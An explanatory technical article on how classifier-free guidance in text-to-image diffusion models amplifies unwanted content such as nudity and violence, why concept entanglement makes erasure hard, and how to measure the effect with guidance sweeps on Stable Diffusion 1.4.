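# Guidance amplification and concept entanglement in diffusion models: why unwanted content is strengthened and hard to remove

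## How a diffusion model turns a prompt into an image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that produces an image from a written description, the prompt, by removing noise from a random starting point in many small steps. Examples include Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL-E 3. Developers train these models on large collections of captioned images, often from the open web, so the models can also produce images their operators don't want, such as pornography, gore or imitations of a living artist. Such images are hard to prevent for two reasons. Classifier-free guidance, the sampling rule that makes images follow their prompts, also strengthens any unwanted content a prompt implies. The models also represent related concepts in overlapping ways, so removing one concept tends to disturb others.

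Much of the research on both problems uses Stable Diffusion, especially version 1.4, whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) trace the model's training data to LAION-2B-en, a set of more than 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs scraped from the web. LAION's compilers labeled potentially inappropriate images but left them in.

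### From noise to picture

Training starts by spoiling pictures. The trainer takes an image $x_0$, draws random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size and mixes the two:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step index $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 (an almost clean image) to near 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the step index and the caption, and estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared distance between that estimate and the true noise.

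Suppose an image consists of just two numbers, (1, −1), the noise is (0.5, 1) and $\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The two mixing weights are then 0.8 and 0.6, and the mixture is (1.1, −0.2). If the network predicts the noise correctly, subtracting 0.6 times the prediction from the mixture and dividing the result by 0.8 gives back (1, −1).

Generation runs in the other direction, starting from pure noise. The network's first estimate of the noise is poor because many pictures are compatible with its input. The sampler therefore removes only a little of the predicted noise, runs the network again on the result, and repeats, typically for around 50 steps. A different random start gives a different picture for the same prompt, so any claim that a model "does not produce" something is a claim about probability, and a few samples without that content are weak evidence for it.

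Most of the theory of guidance interprets the predicted noise in terms of the score, which is the gradient of a noisy image's log probability. The score points in the direction that makes the image more probable fastest. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, state that the predicted noise is approximately the score times minus the noise weight. In the toy example the score is −(0.5, 1)/0.6, or about (−0.83, −1.67), so subtracting predicted noise makes the image more probable. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, shows that a network may equivalently learn the clean image, the noise or the score, and adds that noise is much easier to learn than the clean image. The score is useful because log probabilities add, which lets guidance combine the directions that two predictions imply into a third.

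Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed representation of an image instead of its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail too fine for a viewer to notice, and that a diffusion model working on pixels still spends computation on that detail. They first train an encoder that compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent space, and a decoder that turns the grid back into an image. With a compression factor of 8 along each side, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. All the denoising happens on this grid, and the decoder runs once at the end.

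### Where the words act

A text encoder turns each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and passes these vectors to the denoising network. The encoder is often the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In Stable Diffusion, the denoising network is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid and then enlarges it again. The text influences the image through cross-attention layers at several depths of the U-Net.

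Every location in the image produces a query vector there, and every token of the prompt produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer compares each query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and hands the location the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors. A location whose weights are 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "bird" receives a blend of nine parts "cat" to one part "bird". *A-STAR* (2023), which presents a method for prompts that name several objects, maps these weights for a picture of a cat and a bird, and each word's weights fall on the matching animal.

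Because the layer passes on blends, a concept can appear in the picture without the word that names it. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) point out in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that text encoders often treat a prompt roughly as an unordered bag of words, and that "jockey", "saddle" and "racetrack" can together produce the internal activity associated with a horse. Blocking the word "horse" may therefore not keep horses out of the picture.

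### The guidance rule

A network that merely receives the prompt as one more input may give it too little weight or, as Lu notes, ignore it. An earlier remedy, classifier guidance, trained a separate classifier on noisy images and used its gradient to pull the sample toward the wanted label. Ho and Salimans got rid of the classifier. During training they delete the label from a random share of the examples (10 to 20 percent is typical, according to Lu), and one network thereby learns to predict noise both with a condition and without. For text-to-image models the condition is the prompt, and "without" means an empty prompt. At each sampling step the sampler runs the network both ways and combines the results:

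**guided prediction = unconditional prediction + w × (conditional prediction − unconditional prediction)**

The model estimates the noise once with the real prompt (the conditional prediction) and once with an empty prompt (the unconditional prediction). The difference between the two is the prompt's effect on the estimate, and the guidance scale, *w*, sets how strongly the sampler follows it.

Take the noisy toy image (1.1, −0.2) again. Suppose the unconditional prediction is (0.7, 0.9) and the conditional prediction (0.5, 1). The difference is (−0.2, 0.1). At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, at w = 1 the rule returns the conditional prediction alone, and at w = 5 it returns (0.7, 0.9) + 5 × (−0.2, 0.1) = (−0.3, 1.4), a prediction that the network did not make under either prompt. Working back to the clean image that each prediction implies, the first number is 0.85 with no prompt, 1 at w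 = 1 and 1.6 at w = 5. If that number happened to measure how much bare skin the picture shows, guidance would have carried it well past what the prompt-conditioned model itself estimated. (Real latents have no such tidy coordinates.)

By Bayes' rule, the score given the prompt minus the score without it equals the gradient of the log likelihood of the prompt given the image. Guidance multiplies this gradient by the scale *w* and adds it to the unconditional score, as if sampling from the unconditional distribution multiplied by that likelihood raised to the power *w*. Lu calls the formula heuristic because the result is not the true score of the conditional model for any *w* other than 1. Ho and Salimans add that a neural network's outputs need not be the gradient of any function.

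Papers define the guidance scale w in two ways. Ho and Salimans write the rule as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so w = 0 gives the conditional prediction alone. Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024) also start from 0 in *SafeCFG*. Schramowski and colleagues, Lu, and *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) use the form given above, where w = 1 gives the conditional prediction alone. All scales below use this second convention, so a value of 4 in the first convention is written as 5 here.

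Users rarely keep the guidance scale at 1, and Schramowski and colleagues describe scales of up to 20 as usual. Users raise the scale because, as Ho and Salimans found in their experiments, stronger guidance makes individual images look better and match their class more clearly, though it also reduces the variety among them.

### What counts as unwanted, and where to act

Schramowski and colleagues use seven categories of unwanted content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They concede that what counts as unwanted depends on the viewer, and that a professional artist and a four-year-old need different settings. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adds bias and copyright infringement to the list. Copyright concerns cover two different things, pictures in a protected style and pictures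 that nearly copy a training image.

Unlike other unwanted content, bias can be present even when no single picture is objectionable, because it shows up in the mix of people across many pictures. Schramowski and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images for each of 50 countries from the prompt "[country] body". On average, 35 percent of the images showed nudity, and for Japan more than 75 percent did. The training data was skewed in the same way. Of the 100 LAION images closest to "japanese body", 90 percent showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22 percent across the 50 countries.

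A developer can reduce unwanted content by changing the training data, the sampling or the weights. Filtering the data and retraining is slow, and the new model still produces a good deal of unwanted content. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports 376 detections of nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a set of risky prompts and 197 from version 2.1, whose developers had retrained on filtered images. Schramowski and colleagues also object to removing all such material, because a model that has learned nothing about nudity has no internal direction to steer away from.

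Changes to sampling alter the prediction or the text vectors while the image forms, without changing the network. They take little compute and are easy to adjust, but anyone who has the weights can easily remove them. Concept erasure, also called concept unlearning, includes both these methods and methods that edit the weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. Edits to the weights remain when someone copies the model, but they permanently change a network that has many other uses.

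Filters on prompts or finished images are separate from the model itself. Stable Diffusion ships with an image checker, but Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that showed images the checker would have withheld, apparently without restriction.

### The usual yardsticks

NudeNet detects exposed body parts in an image. Q16 is a classifier that flags a much wider range of inappropriate content, including violence. Schramowski and colleagues, who combine the two, warn that Q16 tends to flag too many images. Their strongest safety setting reached a score of 9 percent overall, and they estimate that Q16's false positive rate is about the same, so a score near 9 percent may mean that little unwanted content is left.

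The standard set of risky prompts is I2P, short for inappropriate image prompts. The same group compiled its 4,703 prompts, all written by real users, by searching a public gallery of generated images with 26 keywords and phrases. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts are toxic as text, so a filter for bad words would have let nearly all of them through. Yet the combined detectors classified 39 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from these prompts as inappropriate, with a range from 34 percent for harassment and illegal activity to 52 percent for shocking images.

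I2P with NudeNet remained a common test for nudity in 2026, but its totals vary between papers even for the same model. For the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detected body parts at a confidence threshold of 0.6, while *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* reports 376. Differences in the threshold or the body parts counted could explain the gap. Readers should compare a method only with the baseline in its own table.

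For harmless prompts, researchers use captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They score the results with FID (Fréchet Inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and with the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. A lower FID and a higher CLIP score are better. Some papers instead report a CLIP distance, where lower is better. FID can differ from human judgments of quality. Under the strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' method, FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, while 63.6 percent of users judged the altered images as good as the originals or better.

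### The two failures

Guidance amplification is the increase in unwanted content in generated images as the guidance scale rises. In two examples chosen by Pan and colleagues, raising the scale improves a picture of a boy riding a skateboard across a parking lot but often makes a portrait of a woman without clothes more explicit. The guidance rule can't distinguish the two cases because its only input is the difference between two predictions. The examples illustrate the effect but don't measure its size.

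Concept entanglement is overlap between a model's internal representations of different concepts, so that changing one changes the others. Wang and colleagues quantify this overlap with an entanglement coefficient, κ, and demonstrate the problem by removing "horse" from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two existing methods. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) retrains the weights so that the model no longer draws a horse when the prompt names one, but the model still draws one when the prompt mentions a jockey. This failure is called leakage. STEREO, a more aggressive method designed to withstand hostile prompts, stops the jockey prompt from producing a horse, but it also leaves the model unable to draw a proper donkey. Losing concepts that were meant to stay is called collateral damage.

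## Why a higher guidance scale strengthens unwanted content

In its simplest form, guidance amplification follows from Bayes' rule, which we can use to calculate which features become more frequent as the guidance scale rises, and by how much. Real samplers don't match this calculation exactly, and since 2024 several groups of theorists have worked out where they differ.

### The tilted distribution

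Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image $x$ under an empty prompt. Let $p(c \mid x)$ be the likelihood of the prompt $c$ given that image, which is roughly the chance that someone captioning the image would write $c$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the probability of the image given the prompt:

$$p(x\mid c)=\frac{p(x)\,p(c\mid x)}{p(c)}$$

The factor $p(c)$ is the same for every image, so it drops out of the score. Guidance, as described earlier, adds *w* times the gradient of $\log p(c \mid x)$ to the unconditional score, which gives the score of

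$$p_w(x\mid c)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{w}$$

This is the tilted distribution. The sign ∝ leaves out a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. At *w* = 1, it is the ordinary conditional distribution. As *w* grows without limit, only the images for which the prompt is most likely keep any probability (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024, *What does guidance do?*).

For two images A and B the constant cancels:

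$$\frac{p_w(A\mid c)}{p_w(B\mid c)}=\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\left(\frac{p(c\mid A)}{p(c\mid B)}\right)^{w}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how common the two images are and does not change with the guidance scale. The exponent applies to the likelihood ratio, so a small advantage there compounds as the scale increases.

### Telling features and common features

Suppose a model draws only two kinds of image, with and without unrequested nudity, and draws both equally often for an empty prompt. Suppose also that the likelihood of a certain prompt is 0.6 given an image with nudity and 0.4 given one without. At guidance scale *w*, the odds of nudity are then 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, to the power *w*. Nudity appears in 60 percent of images at *w* = 1, 77 percent at *w* = 3 and 95 percent at *w* = 7.5.

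Under the same rule, a higher guidance scale can also make unwanted content less likely. Suppose the unwanted kind makes up 75 percent of the pictures for an empty prompt, but its prompt likelihood is 0.2, against 0.3 for the harmless kind. The odds of an unwanted picture over a harmless one are then 3 times (2/3) to the power *w*, which fall as the scale *w* rises.

| Guidance scale *w* | Unwanted share when it is equally common and more telling (0.6 against 0.4) | Unwanted share when it is more common and less telling (0.2 against 0.3) |
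|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 77% | 47% |
| 7.5 | 95% | 12.5% |

Guidance favors the images that most strongly indicate the prompt, which are not necessarily the most common ones. Nudity is probably a strong indicator of the phrase "japanese body" because the two are closely linked in the LAION images. The guidance formula is the same whether or not the user intended that association.

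The arithmetic above assumes that all pictures of one kind have the same likelihood. If they don't, the share of a kind depends on the average of $p(c\mid x)^w$ over its pictures, and at high powers the few pictures with the highest likelihood dominate that average. Suppose the two kinds are again equally common. Every harmless picture has a likelihood of 0.5, while half of the unwanted pictures have 0.8 and the other half almost 0. The unwanted kind has a lower average likelihood (0.4 against 0.5) and makes up 44 percent of the images at w = 1, but 94 percent at w = 7.5. A category that seems safe based on its average likelihood can therefore still contain a small group of images that high guidance makes much more common.

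### Why samplers miss the tilted distribution

The derivation applies to finished images, but nearly all of a sampler's steps operate on noisy ones. To sample from the tilted distribution, the sampler would need the score of that distribution after noise is added. The guidance rule instead combines two scores that the network learned on noisy images, which amounts to tilting after adding noise. This gives a different result from tilting first and then adding noise.

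*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) compares tilting the clean images before adding noise with tilting the noisy images afterward. Tilting first gives a noisy image a weight proportional to the average of $p(c\mid x)^w$ over the clean images it could have come from. Tilting last uses the average of $p(c\mid x)$, raised to the power *w*. Suppose two noisy images are equally probable without a prompt. The first is equally likely to have come from either of two clean images, with likelihoods $p(c\mid x)$ of 0.9 and 0.1, while the second could only have come from clean images with a likelihood of 0.5. At w = 3, the guidance rule, which tilts last, gives both the same weight, 0.5³ = 0.125. Tilting first would give the first noisy image (0.729 + 0.001)/2 = 0.365, almost three times as much as the second. The two orders give the same weights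 at w = 1.

How much this matters for the final images depends on the sampler, as Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove with a case that they can solve exactly. An "image" is a single number with mean 0. Its variance is 2 without a prompt and 1 with it. They compare two standard samplers: DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which is deterministic once it has its random start. Without guidance the two produce the same distribution. With guidance the variances of their outputs separate, as their formulas show:

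| Variance of the output | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution, 2/(w + 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| DDPM with guidance, (2 − 2^(2−2w))/(2w − 1) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| DDIM with guidance, 2^(1−w) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Both samplers produce a narrower distribution than the tilted one, and at w = 7.5 the variance under DDIM is about one-twentieth of the tilted distribution's. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers still appear to behave similarly on real images, but they leave the reason open.

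At any single noise level, guidance tilts the conditional distribution, replacing it with a version reweighted by a likelihood ratio. Finished images come from a chain of noise levels, so this description doesn't necessarily hold for them. It is still common, and *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) uses it.

In place of the simple picture, Bradley and Nakkiran show that guided DDPM, in the limit of very small steps, is equivalent to alternating two kinds of step. The first is an ordinary denoising step toward the conditional distribution, without amplification. The second is a step of Langevin dynamics, a procedure that moves the sample along a score and adds random noise, and that produces samples from the score's distribution if repeated enough times. Here that is the tilted distribution at the current noise level, with an exponent of 2*w* − 1 instead of *w*, so a guidance scale of 7.5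 corresponds to an exponent of 14. Guided DDPM takes only one Langevin step per noise level, which is too few to reach that distribution, so the exponent never has its full effect. When Bradley and Nakkiran ran extra Langevin steps on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the original model, the effective strength of guidance seemed to increase.

### Pushed to the edge

Stronger guidance can also change the samples when the tilted distribution stays the same. Chidambaram and colleagues consider two classes of images that don't overlap, so the likelihood of the wanted class is exactly 1 for its own images and 0 for all others. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power doesn't change it, so the tilted distribution is the same at every positive scale. In their simulations, though, stronger guidance moves the samples to the part of the wanted class farthest from the other class.

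They explain this by following one sample on a line, with the wanted class between 1 and 2 and the other class between −2 and −1. Guidance adds a push away from the other class to the ordinary conditional pull. This push is proportional to w − 1, where w is the guidance scale, and to the probability that the noisy sample belongs to the other class. Early on, under heavy noise, that probability is far from zero, so a large scale pushes the sample well past 2. As the noise falls, the push fades and the conditional pull draws the sample back, but it reaches the outer edge of the wanted class too late to move further in.

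The proof covers only enormous guidance scales, where the natural logarithm of *w* exceeds 1,000, so the support for ordinary scales comes from experiments. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the same overshoot and return appeared once the scale was large enough, and the best-looking samples came at *w* = 4, the largest tested scale without a return. On ImageNet, a much more varied collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the overshoot did not appear even at *w* = 25, though raising the scale kept moving samples along the direction that separates the wanted class from the rest. Chidambaram and colleagues suspect that the overshoot was missing because ImageNet classes are not cleanly separated. They also prove that when the two classes are overlapping Gaussians, which have no edge, samples move outward without limit as *w* grows.

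These results are relevant to how extreme an unwanted feature becomes, rather than how often it appears. Once a portrait plainly shows a woman without clothes, more explicit detail may not raise the likelihood of the prompt, and the tilted distribution then gives no reason for the detail to increase. A push away from everything that doesn't match the prompt does give a reason. Pan and colleagues saw nudity in portraits become more explicit at higher scales, which fits this account but can't confirm it.

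Errors in the network's predictions add to the problem, because during the overshoot a sample passes through regions where training examples are rare. A network can be badly wrong there with almost no effect on its average error. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that for any nonzero level of average error, there are cases in which a sufficiently large scale leaves the sample outside the data distribution. They construct one in which the sample stops moving during the overshoot and never returns. With real images the result is distortion, such as pixel values beyond the valid range. On ImageNet, the largest scale they tested that produced no distortion was w = 5.

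### A result for any distribution

Most of these proofs depend on toy distributions. *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (Li and Jiao, 2025) proves a weaker but much more general result: guidance lowers the expected value of $1/p(c\mid x)$, the reciprocal of the probability that a perfect classifier would assign to the prompt. This expectation stays constant throughout unguided sampling, but guidance lowers it at every step, at a rate proportional to $w - 1$ and to the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores.

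The reciprocal gives most weight to poor matches. An image with a probability of 0.1 contributes 10 to the average and one with 0.9 contributes 1.1, so the result mainly concerns the removal of images that barely fit the prompt. The result also holds only on average. Li and Jiao generated 20,000 ImageNet pictures, 20 for each class, at several scales and compared each with an unguided counterpart. The average improved as the scale rose, but some pictures matched their class less well than their unguided counterparts did.

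The paper treats a lower average as better sample quality. In the first worked example above, the average under the tilted distribution falls from 2 at w = 1 to about 1.7 at w = 7.5, but it falls because unwanted pictures replace harmless ones. This measure can therefore improve even as unwanted content rises sharply, and so can any other measure that scores only agreement with the prompt.

### Early steps, late steps and the collapse of variety

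Most prompts allow several distinct kinds of picture, called modes. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Jin, Shi and Gu, 2025) analyzes how guidance affects these modes and divides sampling into three stages.

- While the noise is heavy, the modes are indistinguishable, and guidance pulls every sample toward an exaggerated version of their weighted average, which lies closer to the heavier modes.
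- At intermediate noise the modes separate and each sample moves to one of them. A region from which samples reach the weaker mode exists at every guidance scale, but strong early guidance has already carried most samples out of it.
- Near the end, guidance draws the samples within each mode closer together, and small differences between them disappear.

Their experiments with large image models are consistent with this. Strong guidance reduced the overall variety of the images when applied in the early steps, and reduced variation in fine detail when applied in the late steps. If an unwanted feature belongs to one mode and not to another, the early steps should largely determine whether it appears.

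Jin and colleagues find that the majority mode wins as the scale rises, but in the second worked example the unwanted kind was the majority at w = 1 and still lost ground. The results differ because their analysis models images drawn without a prompt as a single Gaussian cloud centered on zero. Both modes in their two-mode analysis lie at the same distance from the center, so both are equally common without the prompt, and the mode that is more common with the prompt is also the one that more strongly indicates it. In the worked example, the unwanted kind was the majority because it was common in images generally. To tell which case applies, one has to see what the model draws for an empty prompt.

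Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive an exact formula for what deterministic guidance samples from. It is the tilted distribution multiplied by a correction:

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,w(w-1)\,D(x)\right)$$

Here $D(x)$ is the squared difference between the conditional and unconditional scores, weighted by the rate at which noise enters at each step and summed along the path from noise to the image $x$. Images whose paths cross regions where the two scores differ greatly become less probable than the tilted distribution implies.

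The correction can be large. In the first worked example, suppose that $D$ is 0.1 higher for every unwanted picture than for every harmless one. At w = 7.5 the factor in front of $D$ is about 24, so the correction lowers the odds of an unwanted picture from 21 to about 1.8 and the share of unwanted pictures from 95 percent to 65 percent. $D$ cannot be read from the prompt, and computing it requires following the path of each image. The formula also agrees with the three-stage account on timing. The usual noise rate varies by a factor of roughly 100 during sampling, so with a constant scale the noisy early steps contribute far more than the late ones.

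*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a full solution for a prompt with several modes. It models the images for a prompt as several Gaussian clusters, all equally far from the center of the unconditional distribution, which is again a single Gaussian. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from that center by *w*. For example, if a feature averages 2 without a prompt and the clusters lie at 1 and 3, a scale of 4 moves them to −2 and 6. Guidance also reweights the result toward the image that the sampler would produce if it started from all zeros instead of random noise. This reweighting pulls samples back inward and favors some clusters over others, but it never becomes narrower than a single cluster, so it reduces variety without eliminating it.

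The group looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX-Klein-9B, a newer text-to-image model. Higher scales moved samples outward along the predicted directions but caused no net movement along random ones. For the second effect, they chose prompts whose images split almost evenly between two modes at w = 1, such as a subject facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colors. With FLUX-Klein-9B and 512 random starts per prompt, the mode in the zero-start picture became more common as the guidance scale rose, though some images still showed the other mode even at high scales. A start of exactly zero often gave garbled pictures, so they removed only the coarse structure of the noise. The prompts were harmless and chosen for their even split, so it is unclear how well the test would work for nudity or violence.

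The single Gaussian is the most debatable part of this model. Chidambaram and colleagues let the unconditional distribution contain every class in full detail. In their model the extra push fades once a sample clearly belongs to the wanted class, while in the single-Gaussian model guidance keeps exaggerating the difference until the last step. Pfrommer and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that real models produce much worse images without a prompt than with one. They concede that giving both distributions the same spread is unrealistic, and that their model may no longer apply if unconditional generation improves.

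### Predicting what happens to a particular feature

In the tilted distribution, the likelihood ratio of a feature equals its odds at w = 1 divided by its odds at w = 0. An operator can estimate both odds by generating images with and without the prompt and counting how many contain the feature. If the feature appears in 1 percent of images with an empty prompt (w = 0) and in 5 percent at w = 1, the ratio is about 5.2, and a higher scale should make the feature more frequent. If the feature is less frequent at w = 1 than at w = 0, a higher scale should make it rarer. The same comparison applies to the balance between groups, such as men and women, when the prompt doesn't specify it.

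The direction of such a forecast is more trustworthy than its size. Extending the example gives 59 percent at w = 3 and more than 99.9 percent at w = 7.5, but there are several reasons to doubt these figures. The correction that Jiang and Ma derive may reduce them, and Pfrommer and colleagues found that competing modes survive strong guidance. A few very telling pictures within a category could raise the true figure, or even reverse a forecast that the feature will become rarer. For rare features, the two counts are also unreliable unless they come from many sample images. How fast explicit or violent content actually increases with the scale has to be measured.

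None of the formulas contains a term for harm, and counting the images with a feature doesn't measure how extreme the feature is in each one. The results on overshoot and magnification suggest that a feature becomes more extreme as the guidance scale rises whenever it helps distinguish the prompt's images from all others. They also suggest that weaker guidance in the early steps would do the most to preserve harmless alternatives, though these papers tested schedules for quality and variety, not safety.

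Lowering the guidance scale does not reliably remove unwanted content. In the first worked example, 60 percent of the images still contain nudity at w = 1, where guidance adds nothing. In the second, lowering the scale from 7.5 to 1 raises the share of images with unwanted content from 12.5 to 67 percent.

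## Measuring and reversing the effect on explicit and violent images

A guidance sweep measures how fast explicit or violent content grows with the guidance scale. The tester generates the same set of images at several scales and counts the unwanted ones at each. Pan and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They also trained an add-on, SafeCFG, that is meant to reverse the effect, so that a higher scale removes harmful content.

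### Running a guidance sweep

A sweep of guidance scales has to use the same prompts and random seeds at every scale, so that only the guidance changes. I2P stores a seed and a guidance scale with each prompt. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses both as recorded, but a sweep keeps the seed and overrides the scale. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced ESD, set the scale to 7.5 for the whole I2P set. A sweep repeats that run at each scale with the same sampler and number of steps, and with any built-in image checker switched off.

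Shared seeds also reduce chance error. Suppose a tester compares two guidance scales with 1,000 images each, and about half the images are explicit. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 2.2 percentage points with different seeds, but about 1 point with shared seeds if only 100 images change between explicit and harmless.

One image is too few to judge whether a prompt produces unsafe content, because the same prompt can produce both safe and unsafe images. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. From a model trained on filtered data, they generated 16 images for each of 256 prompts. Of these prompts, 57 percent produced no unsafe images, 40 percent produced some, and 2 percent produced only unsafe images. Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images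 per prompt, which is a reasonable minimum.

The scales should include w = 1 and should lie closest together at the low end, where Pan and colleagues found the steepest change.

The detector needs a written rule for what counts as a detection, because "NudeNet rate" can mean very different things. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet, armpits and bellies, at a confidence threshold of 0.6. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only the anus, female breasts and genitalia, at 0.7. In *ScaleErasure* (2026), which tests a different type of image generator, 485 of the unmodified model's 1,042 detections on I2P were armpits, which the second rule would exclude.

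The detector makes mistakes even with a sensible rule. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reports a manual review in which a nudity detector was only 68 to 73 percent accurate overall, on images chosen because the nudity was easy to see. *VisualErase* (2026) lists armor, male torsos, censor-like blur and puppets among the things that trigger NudeNet. *TEA* (2026) compares two detectors on the same images, which FLUX.1-dev, a newer model, generated from hostile prompts. NudeNet flagged 67.9 percent of them, while LlavaGuard, a classifier built on a vision-language model, flagged 11.5 percent.

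A tester should therefore label a random sample of images by hand, both flagged and unflagged, and correct the count:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{flagged rate}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false positive rate}}$$

The detection rate is the share of explicit images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless images that it flags by mistake. If these rates are 80 and 5 percent, a flagged rate of 30 percent corresponds to a true rate of about 33 percent, and a flagged rate of 11 percent corresponds to a true rate of 8 percent. The hand-labeled sample has to cover every guidance scale, because high guidance often oversaturates colors, as *The Silent Assistant* (2024) notes, and a detector may err more often on such images. The labelers can also grade severity, which a simple count does not measure. The annotators for *Harmful Content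 Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) used a four-point scale that takes into account how graphic an image is.

Finally, a sweep needs a measure of image quality, since a model can appear safe just because its images are bad. Early in training, the models of Friedrich and colleagues produced only noise, and the detector classified none of it as unsafe. FID and the CLIP score on harmless prompts detect a general collapse of this kind, but they don't measure whether the images for the risky prompts still show the rest of the requested scene. A person or a vision-language model has to check that separately.

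### The sweep on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Pan and colleagues sorted the I2P prompts into three groups. They applied NudeNet to the nudity group and Q16 to the groups for violence and illegal acts, and measured quality on COCO captions. The second column converts their scales to *w*.

| Scale in the paper | *w* | NudeNet | Q16, violence | Q16, illegal acts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% | 39% | 29% | 30.34 |
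| 1.5 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% | 35% | 9.31 |
| 3 | 4 | 53% | 44% | 34% | 9.80 |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | 51% | 43% | 33% | 11.37 |
| 6 | 7 | 56% | 44% | 35% | 12.89 |
| 7.5 | 8.5 | 61% | 45% | 36% | 14.16 |
| 9 | 10 | 60% | 45% | 37% | 15.48 |

The NudeNet rate is more than five times as high at w = 8.5 as at w = 1, and most of the increase comes before w = 4. Part of the first jump may be an effect of image quality. The images at w = 1 are poor (FID 30.34), and NudeNet may miss badly drawn bodies. Similarly, when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered model on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures, the share of unsafe images rose from 16.6 to 25.3 percent, and they suggest that greater realism was the reason. The next increase, from 31 percent at w = 2.5 to 53 percent at w = 4, is harder to explain by image quality because FID barely changes.

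Above w = 4 the curve flattens far more than a simple tilted distribution would predict. The odds of a flagged image rise by a factor of 3.6 between w = 1 and w = 2.5. At that pace, about 99 percent of the images would be flagged at w = 8.5, but the actual figure is 61 percent. This could be because the total mixes many prompts. For some, nudity is a strong indicator of the prompt, and nearly all their images soon contain it as w rises. For others it is a weak indicator or none at all. An average over such prompts levels off even if each prompt follows the formula exactly. The correction that Jiang and Ma derived could also flatten the curve, and the data in the table are not enough to separate the two explanations.

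The small reversals, such as the fall from 53 to 51 percent between w = 4 and w = 5.5, are probably noise. Pan and colleagues give no margins of error, and elsewhere in the paper they list the violence rate at w = 8.5 as 46 percent instead of 45. When Friedrich and colleagues changed only the generation seeds, with 10,000 images per run, the unsafe rate of each model trained on unfiltered data had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. The rate for one model trained on filtered data varied much more, from 11.4 to 19.9 percent.

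The height of the nudity curve is also uncertain, since Pan and colleagues don't state the threshold or which body parts count. *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via external conditioning* (2025) found sexual content in only 15.9 percent of the default model's images, on an I2P subset that also covered violence and harassment. The Q16 figures are easier to confirm, because Schramowski and colleagues reported values close to those at the upper end of the sweep. Using Q16 and NudeNet combined, they found 43 percent for violence and 34 percent for illegal activity in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

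### Why violence rises less than nudity

Over the whole sweep, the violence rate rises by 6 percentage points and the rate for illegal acts by 8, compared with 49 for nudity. The detectors explain some of this difference. Q16 learned from photographs that people in the United States rated from immoral to moral, so it may respond to the overall impression of a scene, which even a poor image can convey, while NudeNet has to find a particular body part. Q16's false positives also raise its rates at every scale, but they don't make the rates climb as the scale increases. They can't account for most of the 39 percent at w = 1, because Schramowski and colleagues put Q16's false positive rate at about 9 percent.

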